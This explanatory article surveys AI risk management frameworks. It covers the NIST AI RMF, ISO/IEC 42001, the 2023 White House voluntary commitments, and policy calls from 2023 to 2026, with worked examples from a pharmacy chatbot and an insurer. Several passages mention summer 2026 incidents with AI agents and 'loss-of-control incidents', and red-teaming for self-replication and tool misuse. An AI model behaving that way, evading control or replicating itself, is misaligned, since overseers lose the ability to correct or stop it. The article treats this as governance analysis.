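# Government and industry risk management frameworks for AI: the calls for them and their results

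## What an AI risk management framework is and who has called for one

An AI risk management framework is a written method by which an organisation finds, measures, reduces and oversees the risks of its AI systems. The organisation may be a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool, a bank that scores loan applications, or one of the few companies that build frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable of their time. Airlines, nuclear plants and medical device makers have used such methods for decades, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes general versions that any firm can adopt. Since 2023, researchers, companies, campaign groups and heads of government have called for versions suited to AI. Several now exist, ranging from voluntary guidance to law.

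Older AI risk standards are hard to apply to general-purpose models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that standards bodies wrote most of them for narrow systems, before general-purpose models arrived. The maker of a narrow system can state what it is for and list what might go wrong. This is harder for a general-purpose model, because one customer may use it to draft letters and another to hunt for security holes, and what it can do depends partly on the tools and instructions that users add. ISO's documents also define risk in more than one way. The general standard, ISO 31000, defines it as any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, good or bad, while ISO's guide for safety standards defines it as the probability and severity of harm to people. A late product launch is a risk under the first definition but not the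 second, so a company that writes its own framework has to choose which one to use.

### The four tasks

Most frameworks contain the same four tasks, though they divide the work differently. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) lists them as identifying the risks, analysing them against a risk tolerance, reducing them, and governing the process. These tasks correspond closely to the Map, Measure, Manage and Govern functions in the framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has no power to regulate AI. Suppose, for example, that a pharmacy chain wants a chatbot on its website to answer questions about medicines.

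The first step is to identify the risks. The project team reads published catalogues of AI risks and lists those that apply, such as a wrong dose, a missed interaction between two drugs, or a leak of someone's health details. Testers then attack the chatbot without a list to follow, which engineers call open-ended red teaming. They may find, for instance, that it loses track of an allergy in a long conversation. The team also writes down how each bad answer could lead to an injury. For example, a parent asks about a child's dose, the chatbot reads the child's weight in pounds as kilograms, the parent trusts the answer, and the child gets more than twice the right amount.

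The analysis needs a risk tolerance, meaning the greatest risk the organisation says it will accept, ideally stated as a likelihood and a severity. Say the chain will accept, per million conversations, one dosing answer bad enough to put someone in hospital. Nobody can observe that rate before launch, so the team measures two stand-ins. One is how often the bare model gives such an answer in tests, which Campos and colleagues call a key risk indicator. The other is how often a safety filter catches the answer, a key control indicator. If the model errs once in 10,000 conversations and the filter misses one error in 100, then

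1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

and the chatbot just meets the tolerance. Any two of these numbers fix the third. If a new version of the model errs once in 1,000 conversations, the filter may miss only one error in 1,000. The testing is laborious as well: to be 95% confident that the bare model errs less than once in 10,000 times, the team needs about 30,000 test conversations in a row without a dangerous answer.

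To reduce the risk, the chain builds that filter, sends every question about children to a human pharmacist, and reads the logs after launch, because customers will ask things that testers did not. If the filter cannot reach the required rate, the chain delays the launch. A frontier developer must also guard the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the filter.

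Governance determines who makes decisions about risk. Campos and colleagues want a named owner for each risk, auditors who can challenge decisions independently, and a board that oversees how senior managers handle risk. In the pharmacy, the manager with a launch deadline should not be the only person who can approve the launch.

Risk tolerance is the hardest part to carry over to frontier models. In aviation, regulators set it. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues think regulators should do the same for AI, through a democratic process, because the tolerance represents how much risk society will accept. Until then, they want developers to state their own. Their example is a maximum 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

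Developers have mostly not done so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, and no company reached 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Companies used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions for them. Stating a number would let everyone see if a company later doubled it, even though the number would be a guess based on expert estimates. AI developers have no record of catastrophes comparable to airlines' long accident records, so a 10% ceiling will not soon have the standing of the aviation figure.

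### From guidance to law

The consequences of ignoring a framework depend on its legal standing. Companies face no penalty for ignoring guidance, such as the ISO standards and the NIST framework, and can use all, some or none of it. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law obliges a company to make or keep. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, for example, AI developers promised to publish their own frameworks. A company that breaks such a commitment loses some reputation if the breach becomes known.

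A code of practice is backed by law. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Developers can show that they meet these duties by signing the Act's code, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that satisfies set criteria. Binding rules go further because companies cannot opt out. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what would count as a violation.

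In California, the state enforces a framework that the company itself writes, so vague wording makes the framework harder to violate. A developer can hardly break a promise that it "may consider" a pause, and Stelling and colleagues found language like that for significant actions in most of the twelve frameworks. Most frontier practice is still voluntary. According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a summary of that expert review, many companies have published voluntary frameworks, while only a few jurisdictions have begun to turn risk management into formal requirements.

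### The calls of 2023

Calls for AI risk management frameworks differ most in who would write the rules, who would check compliance and what would follow a breach. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared five US proposals in *AI Governance at the Frontier* and also considered whether the proposed tools would achieve what their backers want.

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks, published the best-known early call, an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter, which more than 31,000 people eventually signed, asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Labs and independent experts would use the time to jointly write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit and oversee. Systems that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond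 a reasonable doubt". If the labs did not pause quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, a certification system and legal liability for harm.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, denied signing the letter and rejected its premise, and others also disowned their signatures, as ITPro reported in *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development*. Other critics interpreted the letter as a call to ban AI. The Future of Life Institute replied in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023) that it did not want to stop all research or withdraw products already on the market. A more serious weakness was the standard of proof, because nobody had a method for showing that a large model was safe beyond a reasonable doubt, and six months was a short time to develop one.

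In Microsoft's *Governing AI* (May 2023), the company's president, Brad Smith, asked governments and companies to adopt the NIST framework, then four months old, and suggested that governments could speed adoption through procurement rules. Suppliers that ignored the framework would then risk losing government customers, a real penalty even though the framework itself is only guidance.

Smith also asked for legislation. Operators of AI that controls power grids, water systems or city traffic would have to build in "safety brakes", and the government would decide which systems count and ensure that operators test the brakes regularly. Existing law would cover most everyday applications. Microsoft wanted a new agency to license the most capable models.

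The most detailed of the three calls came in October 2023 from researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of the neural networks behind current AI, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. *Science* published the final version in May 2024. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) argues that evaluators can sometimes show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot reliably show that it lacks one, since a slightly different test or some further training may bring the ability out. It concludes that the burden of proof should fall on developers, who would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that their plans keep risk within acceptable limits, as companies do in aviation and for medical devices.

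Under this plan, governments would set the risk thresholds and employ experts to examine the safety cases. They would also require incident reports, protect whistleblowers, and make developers give outside auditors deep access to models from the start of development. Requirements would tighten automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows, so that people who disagree about the speed of progress could still agree on the law. Developers would be liable if their safety claims later proved false, and governments would be ready to license the most capable systems or halt their development.

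Bengio and colleagues wanted companies to do two things sooner. Major technology companies and public funders should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The paper estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications are about safety. Until regulation is complete, companies should also publish "if-then" commitments, which name the safeguards they will apply if a model shows a given dangerous ability.

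### The calls of 2026

Calls from 2026 put more emphasis on mandatory rules, and their backers cite recent events. In September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Cause wrote to US Senate leaders about incidents with AI agents that summer and several whistleblower accounts. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation signed and published the letter (ARI, 2026). A month earlier, ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) had proposed that developers report confidentially to the federal government every quarter on how far they have automated AI research, and report material changes within four business days. ARI argues that automated research is the ability most likely to advance faster than any fixed timetable for revising standards.

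*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), another US proposal, borrows from the rules for nuclear facilities and disease laboratories, which set required safeguards for each hazard level. Federal agencies would publish a similar scale for AI within six months, with levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission also called in September for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies, including France, the United Kingdom, Japan, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), committing themselves to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Microsoft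 went further in December with *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), the successor to its 2023 blueprint, which cites six months of loss-of-control incidents and calls for mandatory government testing before the most advanced models are released.

| Call | Who would write the rules | Who would check | What would follow a breach or a bad result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coalition letter, ARI | The US government, under a law from Congress | Independent auditors, in mandatory audits | Enforcement, with the penalties left to Congress |
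| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | NIST, national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies | Independent examiners inside the companies | Consequences for companies that hide known risks |
| Paris Declaration | National authorities, with a common framework from governments, researchers and developers | National authorities and independent evaluators | No stated penalty |
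| Microsoft, December 2026 | Governments, drawing on industry practice | The company, outside assessors and, at the frontier, government testers | Further tests and safeguards, then limits on computing power or stronger public control |

The empty cell in the Paris row drew immediate criticism. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA called the declaration too weak, and that the signatories agreed on no shared limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Developers did make a concrete promise to be able to shut their models down, even during training and internal use. Their promise to support outside evaluation is looser because it applies "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which a company can satisfy without changing what it does.

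All four proposals depend on somebody being able to check compliance. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published in the online law journal Just Security, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that allow for verification, reporting and independent audit. This matters because a rule that nobody can check works like a voluntary commitment, even when it is law.

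### Whether companies should help to write the rules

The case for joint action is that companies and governments each have something the other lacks. Companies have the models and the staff who know how they behave, while governments have legal authority and knowledge about attackers. *Check Before Launch*, a memo from the US think tank Third Way, would require consultation with intelligence agencies for any safety evaluation, because classified information may determine whether a model is safe to release. A company that tests alone may not know which weapon a hostile group is already trying to build. But Bengio and colleagues doubt that governments can quickly learn to evaluate frontier models well, which is one reason they want developers to produce the safety case. An article in Just Security observes that a government still needs the leading labs even if it declines to regulate them.

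Critics reply that companies will then shape the rules that bind them. The coalition behind the September letter wrote that technology companies "cannot be allowed to set their own rules" on the safety of their products, and Wheeler (2026), in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, likewise wants a way to ensure that labs decide in the public interest. Microsoft says it took part in the process that produced the NIST framework, and it then urged everyone to adopt it. OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal framework, on 2 June, one day after a White House executive order on AI and in the same week that its chief executive met congressional leaders. Khan (2026) notes this timing in a critique with the same title.

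Stelling and colleagues studied frameworks that companies wrote alone. They found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which would let the whole industry loosen its standards together, and that some revisions weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification. These findings are better evidence that industry involvement weakens rules than companies' presence when rules were drafted, which does not prove that the rules came out weaker.

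One reply, which Microsoft now supports, is that governments should build on emerging industry practice but keep authority over the requirements. Bengio and colleagues suggest that regulators use the best commitments any company has made to inform standards for all. This could improve on current practice. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, while the median score is 18%. Copying could not raise the score above 54%, so a regulator who wanted more would have to look outside the industry.

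Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, proposes leaving more of risk management to companies but putting their money at stake. Frontier developers would belong to a mutual insurer, which would enforce standards, arrange peer review of incidents and pool safety research. Each member would then have a financial reason to want its rivals to be careful. But this incentive covers only the losses the insurer has to pay, and the losses from a catastrophe could exceed everything the members own.

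### Present harms and future ones

Within days of the March 2023 letter, critics in civil society objected to its focus. The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who runs a nonprofit research institute, and their co-authors on a 2021 paper that the letter cites argued that talk of hypothetical future minds drew attention away from existing harms, such as the exploitation of workers and a flood of synthetic media. Work on rules for future systems also takes up legislators' limited time and regulators' limited staff. A company gives up little today when it agrees to rules for a model that does not exist yet, whereas a rule on hiring software affects products it already sells.

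Bengio and colleagues answered that this "is not a question of either/or", because present and emerging risks often share mechanisms and solutions. The Future of Life Institute took a similar position in October 2023, when it joined Encode Justice, a youth campaign group, in a letter asking for three US policies to address both current and future harms. The argument holds for tools such as incident reports, audits and liability, which can be as useful against discriminatory algorithms as against bioweapons. It is weaker on the scope of laws, because a law that applies only to frontier models with catastrophic potential does not protect a job applicant whom a small, ordinary program rejects unfairly.

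The calls of 2023 were broader in scope than the later ones. The pause letter's signatories worried about propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control, and asked for watermarks on synthetic content. Microsoft wanted existing law applied to everyday uses of AI and labels on AI-made video. Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors name discrimination and misinformation among the harms, though most of their measures concern frontier systems. Among the later calls, the September coalition mentions products that endanger users and asks Congress to consider child safety rules for chatbots, but its minimum demands concern advanced AI. The Paris signatories emphasized cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and the US hazard scale covers only those dangers. China's government has kept a wider scope in its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0. According to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*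 (2026), that framework distinguishes risks within the technology, risks in its application and risks that derive from its use, and a separate framework covers AI agents.

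## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

Congress directed NIST to develop a voluntary AI risk framework in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. NIST worked on it for 18 months and published version 1.0 on 26 January 2023, along with a Playbook of suggestions for applying it. More than 240 organisations from industry, academia, civil society and government contributed, and NIST received about 400 sets of formal comments on the drafts. According to NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the agency also held three workshops and took comments on an earlier concept paper.

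NIST wrote the framework for organisations of any size in any sector, whether they build AI or buy it. This breadth makes the framework less specific. It contains no maximum error rate, compulsory test or deadline, and no single error limit could suit both a hospital and a games studio.

The first part of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) explains what NIST means by trustworthy AI. A system should be valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair, with harmful biases managed. The framework describes validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics, since openness about how a model works is little help if its predictions are wrong. Some of the others can conflict. For example, an insurer that wants to check whether it treats ethnic groups equally has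 to know or estimate its customers' ethnicity, which they may prefer to keep private.

### Govern, Map, Measure and Manage

The second part, the Core, contains the four functions. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides them into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes an outcome, and the organisation chooses how to achieve it. Map 1.5, for example, reads in full: "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented."

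Govern applies to the whole organisation. A company keeps an inventory of its AI systems, plans how to retire them safely, and prepares for failures in high-risk systems it gets from other firms. It also trains its staff and documents who is responsible for what. Under Govern 2.3, "Executive leadership of the organization takes responsibility for decisions" about AI risk.

In the Map function, the team writes down one system's purpose, the setting it will be used in, its users, the laws that apply and the likely consequences of its errors. Map 2.2 covers "the AI system's knowledge limits" and how people will use and oversee the output. In the Playbook, NIST also asks teams to discuss alternatives that don't use AI. After this, the organisation should know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead.

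Measure is the longest function, with 22 subcategories. It calls for the organisation to test the system before launch and regularly afterwards, starting with the most significant risks, and to record any risks it cannot measure. Outside assessors, or internal experts who did not build the system, help review it. Measure 2.6 is the most demanding subcategory, because the organisation has to demonstrate that the system is safe and that its remaining risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance". But the organisation chooses that tolerance, so a company that tolerates a great deal of risk can satisfy Measure 2.6 with a dangerous system.

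In the Manage function, the organisation uses the results to decide whether development or deployment should proceed. It then chooses a response to each serious risk, and its options include "mitigating, transferring, avoiding, or accepting" it. The organisation may accept a risk if it documents what remains for buyers and users. Under Manage 2.4, named people have the means to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose behaviour departs from its intended use. When something goes wrong, the organisation tells the people affected.

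NIST expects most users to begin with Govern and Map, but it does not require a particular order and says the actions "do not constitute a checklist".

### An insurer's scoring model

Suppose a company sells home insurance and wants a machine-learning model to score applications. The model predicts the cost of a customer's claims next year from the age of the house, the state of the roof, past claims and the postcode. The insurer charges its normal price if the prediction is low, charges more if it is middling, and refuses the application if it passes a cut-off.

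Under the Govern function, the insurer adds the model to its inventory, makes the head of underwriting the model's owner, and gives the chief risk officer the power to switch it off.

Under Map, the team records that the model was trained on ordinary houses, so applications for houseboats and castles go to a human. The team also notes that where ethnic groups live in different districts, a postcode can act as a proxy for ethnicity, even though the model never receives applicants' ethnicity. The insurer sets a tolerance for the refusal rate in mostly minority districts, which may be at most two percentage points higher than elsewhere among applicants with similar houses and claims histories. Finally, the team compares the model with the pricing table that underwriters already use. If the model is barely more accurate, the insurer may decide not to use it.

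Under Measure, analysts who did not build the model run it on past applications and compare its predictions with the claims that followed. They then take 2,000 similar applications from each type of district and find that the model refuses 9% in the minority districts and 5% elsewhere. The 95% confidence interval for the gap, in percentage points, is

4 ± 1.96 × √(9 × 91/2,000 + 5 × 95/2,000) ≈ 4 ± 1.6

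or about 2.4 to 5.6. Even the low end exceeds the tolerance. With only 200 applications of each type, the interval would run from about −1 to 9, and the insurer could not tell whether it had a problem. A small insurer may never have enough data to test a tolerance as tight as this one.

Under Manage, the insurer can replace the postcode with data on floods and burglaries, raise the cut-off for refusal, or send every refusal to an underwriter, and then run the same test again. If none of these changes brings the gap within two points, it keeps the old pricing table. If it uses the model, it repeats the comparison every month and lets refused applicants appeal.

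### The Generative AI Profile

A profile adapts the framework to a particular technology or setting. NIST released one for generative AI on 26 July 2024, a year and a half after the main document, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. Dhiman (2026) counts twelve risk areas in the profile and more than 200 suggested actions, which NIST links to the four functions (*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*).

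An anonymous online summary, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, lists the twelve areas. Four are kinds of bad output: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; dangerous, violent or hateful content; obscene or degrading content; and confabulation, or false statements that a model presents as fact. Six more are data privacy, environmental impacts, harmful bias, information integrity, information security and intellectual property. "Human-AI configuration" covers problems in how people and systems work together, such as people relying too much on a system. "Value chain and component integration" covers problems that an organisation inherits from its suppliers.

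The actions are more concrete than the subcategories, but many organisations cannot carry out all of them. One action under Manage 3.1 is to take reasonable measures to review training data for weapons information and intellectual property, and to remove it where appropriate. A developer can do that, but an insurer that pays for access to another company's model never sees the training data. It can only ask the supplier what it did and put the answer in a contract.

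### A language-model assistant for the same job

Now suppose that the insurer gives its underwriters an assistant built on a language model. The assistant reads the application, the surveyor's report and the broker's emails, then drafts a summary and a recommendation with reasons. The underwriter decides and signs. This arrangement is harder to govern than the scoring model, though it may look safer because a person makes every decision.

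The first difficulty is that ownership is divided. The head of underwriting is responsible for the decisions, the IT department manages the contract, and the supplier can update the model without asking either of them. The inventory may also be incomplete. The insurer has listed one tool as summarising files, but some underwriters have started using it to write refusal letters.

The purpose the team recorded under Map can go out of date even if the software does not change. In the first month, underwriters read the file and use the assistant's summary as a reminder. By the sixth month, with forty files to clear each day, many read only the summary. For those underwriters, the assistant's summary now determines which facts they see, although the documentation still describes the assistant as advisory.

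That change also undermines the measurements. Say the assistant leaves out an important fact in 2% of its summaries. Underwriters who read the whole file catch nine omissions in ten, so

2% × 1/10 = 0.2%

of decisions rest on an incomplete picture. Underwriters who only skim catch three in ten, and the figure becomes

2% × 7/10 = 1.4%

The risk has grown sevenfold although the model has not changed, so testing the model alone would miss the increase. To detect it, the insurer would have to plant errors in a sample of files and count how many its staff notice. Bias is also harder to trace. Analysts can test whether changing only the postcode in a file changes the recommendation, but the decision also depends on how much each underwriter trusts the recommendation.

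The insurer could adjust the scoring model by moving a cut-off, but with the assistant it has to change how people work. It could make underwriters write down their own view before they see the draft, remove the recommendation but keep the summary, or lower the daily quota. Each option loses some of the time that the insurer bought the assistant to save. The supervisor who notices the skimming probably cannot change the quota, and the executive who sets it probably does not know about the problem.

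### A simulated test of the framework

Simons and Broniatowski (2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, tested a similar pair of systems in consumer lending: a model that scores loan applicants and a language-model "copilot" for the staff who assess them. The researchers work at George Washington University, and an institute funded by NIST and the National Science Foundation supported the study. A language model, GPT-5.5, played every employee, and the researchers did not observe any real organisation.

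For each response, GPT-5.5 received the framework, a job, a system and a problem. The four jobs were senior executive, line executive, middle manager and system owner. The three problems were a badly justified refusal, an apparent disparity in lending to a protected group, and staff who had drifted into relying too much on the system. Five runs of each combination produced

4 jobs × 2 systems × 3 problems × 5 runs = 120 responses

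A language model then scored each response separately, mainly on three measures. "Structural fit" meant that the framework suited the system as people actually used it. "Governance value" meant that the proposed work would help the organisation see a problem, make a decision or correct something, beyond producing documents. "Risk reduction" also required a concrete mechanism that would plausibly make harm less likely or less severe.

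| System | Full structural fit | Governance value | Plausible risk reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scoring model | 60 of 60 | 27 of 60 | 17 of 60 |
| Language-model copilot | 33 of 60 | 30 of 60 | 5 of 60 |

All 120 responses got full marks for understanding the job and for turning the framework into tasks that suited it. The two systems scored about equally on governance value, but the copilot scored much worse on risk reduction. None of the 20 responses about staff relying too much on the copilot met the threshold for risk reduction, even though 16 had full structural fit. The simulated staff could see the drift but had no convincing way to correct it.

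Job made an even bigger difference. The senior executives' responses produced governance value in 30 cases out of 30, the line executives' in 18, the middle managers' in 6 and the system owners' in 3. The result is partly circular, because the scoring rubric gives credit for a connection to someone with authority, and executives have authority by definition. Simons and Broniatowski treat the pattern as a sign of where organisations place authority, and caution against concluding that executives reason better.

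The comparison between the two systems is more informative, but it still only describes what GPT-5.5 writes. The paper's very small p-values show that the pattern would probably recur if someone ran the same prompts again, but they are not evidence about banks. No human second rater checked the scores. The researchers argue that the test was lenient because the simulated employees knew unusually well who held which powers. But real employees have advantages that a prompt leaves out. A middle manager may have lunch with the head of lending, or know from experience which complaint will get attention. The study offers a good explanation of how a company could follow the framework and change little, but it does not show how often that happens.

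It recommends that NIST's guidance identify, for each activity, which decision the activity improves, who interprets the result, who has the authority to act and what that person can do. At the insurer, that might mean sending the monthly count of missed errors to the executive who sets the quota, and agreeing on the level at which the quota will be lowered.

### Certification under ISO/IEC 42001

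NIST does not certify anyone. The main option for a company that wants outside certification of its AI governance is ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in December 2023. Dhiman describes it as the first international standard to set requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to control its AI.

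The standard has the same structure as ISO's standards for quality and information security, which many companies already follow. The organisation plans its controls, carries them out, checks the results and corrects what went wrong, then repeats the cycle. It has to assess its risks, as well as the impact on people where a system could seriously affect them. An annex lists 38 controls under nine objectives. An accredited body audits the organisation and issues a certificate, which typically lasts three years, with annual surveillance audits.

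The certificate covers the organisation's overall AI governance. At the insurer, an auditor could check that the scoring model has an owner, that someone assessed its risks and that managers followed up on bad results. The standard does not set the two-point limit on refusal rates, because it leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to context, contracts or law. An insurer could hold a valid certificate even while its model discriminated, if its processes met the standard.

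The two documents work well together. The framework's 22 Measure subcategories help an engineer decide what to test, while the certificate gives a customer or an insurer's business partners something to ask for. Yearly audits also make it harder to let the process lapse. But they do not remove the weakness that Simons and Broniatowski describe, because auditors can check documents more easily than they can check whether a supervisor can get a quota changed.

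### Who uses it, and whether it reduces harm

Adoption of the framework is hard to count because there is no certificate and no fixed minimum. NIST tells organisations in its FAQ that they may borrow "as many – or as few" of the Playbook's suggestions as apply to them. A bank that tests every model against its risk tolerance and a start-up that copied the framework's four headings into a policy can both truthfully report that they use it. When NIST released version 1.0, it also published statements from organisations that had committed "to use or promote" the framework, but a company can promote it without changing its own systems.

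Dhiman calls the framework widely adopted, while Simons and Broniatowski describe a gap between awareness and adoption, citing a 2025 article by F. H. Kolo on mid-sized enterprises. Both could be right if many companies refer to the framework but fewer have reorganised their work around it. A survey could separate the two groups by asking companies which of the framework's 72 outcomes they have achieved, and whether the framework has ever led them to delay, alter or withdraw a system. The second question is more useful, because a company that has used the framework for three years without changing a decision has probably gained little from it.

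Neither the framework nor the stress test shows that adopting the framework reduces harm. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, the part of the framework on its effectiveness describes benefits that users can expect, which are predictions. The stress test scored whether a simulated plan would plausibly reduce risk and did not measure harm. A convincing study might track wrongful refusals at a group of insurers before and after they adopted the framework, and compare them with similar insurers that did not. The researchers would still have to allow for the fact that careful companies are more likely to adopt the framework and would probably have fewer accidents anyway.

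### How laws give it force

The framework is voluntary, but a law can reward companies for following it. Colorado's original AI Act, SB 24-205, did this through an affirmative defence, which lets a defendant avoid liability even if the accusation is otherwise correct. Dhiman reports that the Act recognised both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for that defence. To support it, an accused insurer could have produced its inventory, test results and record of who approved the model. Colorado repealed and replaced the statute in 2026, so companies can no longer rely on the defence in its original form.

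A defence of this kind gives companies a reason to keep good records, but if NIST lets users pick among 72 subcategories, a court has to decide how many are enough. An insurer that skipped only the fairness tests would have followed most of the framework but missed what mattered in its case. An ISO certificate is simpler to prove, though it has the limits described above. Legislators could avoid much of this uncertainty by naming the outcomes a company must document, such as a stated risk tolerance and test results within it.

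Purchasing, the route Microsoft proposed in 2023, is another source of pressure. According to Dhiman, the framework is increasingly an expected baseline in US agencies and procurement. White House support has been less consistent. A 2023 executive order promoted the framework, but the White House rescinded that order in January 2025. The framework remained available because NIST had published it under an Act of Congress, not under the order.

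### The revision and the missing version 2.0

According to NIST's summary, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the framework. Within the Core, the clearest target is Govern 3, a category on workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. The subcategories don't mention misinformation or climate change by name, but Measure 2.12 covers environmental impact and Measure 2.11 covers fairness and bias. It is unclear from the summary whether NIST must change either of them.

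Losing Govern 3 would matter less to the insurer than losing Measure 2.11. Govern 3.1 calls for a varied team, including people from different disciplines, to make risk decisions, and someone who knows the local districts might be the first to spot the problem with postcodes. Analysts test for that problem under Measure 2.11. Deleting either entry would not change anti-discrimination law, so a company that dropped its tests in response to a new edition would still be liable under that law.

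NIST has not published the revised text. In August 2026 its resource centre still carried the notice "A revised version is in progress". Some websites have announced a new edition. CallSphere's *NIST AI RMF 2.0 update*, for example, reported that NIST had issued a draft version 2.0 on 8 April 2026, with a profile for AI agents, but NIST lists no such draft on its main page for the framework. NIST did release a concept note on 7 April for a profile on critical infrastructure.

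The next edition may not be called 2.0, because NIST changes the first version number only for major revisions. NIST plans to formally review the framework by 2028. Following an executive order of 29 September 2026, it is also replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications. NIST's topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), which it updated the day after the order, still lists the framework as the AI Risk Management Framework.

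### A profile for critical infrastructure

The April document, by Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Concept Note*, is a plan for a profile that would give guidance on AI in systems such as industrial plants and the networks that control them. It places no duties on operators. The possible uses of AI it lists include agents that respond to cyberattacks on their own, robots with backup safety systems, and software that monitors a plant for conditions outside those in which engineers verified it. The profile would help an operator choose risk management practices and then tell its suppliers, in terms they can act on, what a trustworthy system has to do.

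NIST wants operators and suppliers to help write the document. On its *Concept Note* page, it invites them to join a mailing list and a planned Slack channel, and it is asking for examples of current uses, conflicting rules and points of confusion. Sheh and Stanley give no date for a draft.

The hardest part may be providing the behaviour that infrastructure operators expect from their equipment. The note lists a need for deterministic behaviour, which means that the same input always produces the same output, and for systems that fail safely. Engineers can build a valve controller that way, but a language model in ordinary use may answer the same question differently on two occasions, and its errors are difficult to list in advance. One of the note's examples points to a partial solution. A robot uses AI to sense its surroundings, but a simple deterministic controller can still stop it safely.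 An operator could test that controller thoroughly even if it could not test the AI as thoroughly. This approach works less well for an agent that responds to cyberattacks, because shutting down part of a network may cut off the service the operator is trying to protect.

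## The White House voluntary commitments of 2023

The NIST framework lets each organisation choose its own goals, but in July 2023, six months after the framework's release, the Biden administration secured the same eight public commitments from seven leading AI companies. The commitments included no penalty for breaking them, and the White House set up no system for checking whether the companies kept them.

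### Who signed, and what changed between rounds

The White House announced the first seven signatories on 21 July: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September. Apple joined in July 2024, which brought the total to 16.

The administration brokered the first agreement, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2023). The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) called the promises "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". The companies said they intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

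The companies that signed in September received a revised version of the July commitments. The published texts do not make clear who asked for which wording, but the changes give some idea of the bargaining. In July, the promises about particular models covered only models more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a company that never caught up with GPT-4 would have had no model to test. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), applies those promises to any model more powerful than the signatory's own best, which is stricter for a smaller developer. Other changes loosened the terms by requiring companies to test for the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case" and to share information only as far as privacy law and their contracts allowed.

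### The eight promises

The first two promises concern safety. Companies will have staff and outside experts red-team major new models, paying attention to weapons, cyberattacks, the use of tools and physical systems, self-replication, and bias. They will also "work toward" sharing information about risks with each other and governments, and will set up or join a forum for this.

The third and fourth commitments concern security. The companies promise to keep unreleased model weights in a secure environment, limit access to people whose jobs require it, and run a programme to detect insider threats. They also promise to reward outsiders who report weaknesses, through new bounties, contests or prizes, or by adding AI systems to their existing bug bounty programmes.

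The other four commitments come under the heading of trust. Companies will mark AI-made audio and images so that users can recognise them. They will publish a report with each significant new model, covering its abilities, limitations, safety tests, and suitable and unsuitable uses. They will "prioritize" research on societal risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy. They will also develop AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change, though this has little to do with risk management, since a company might do it for profit anyway.

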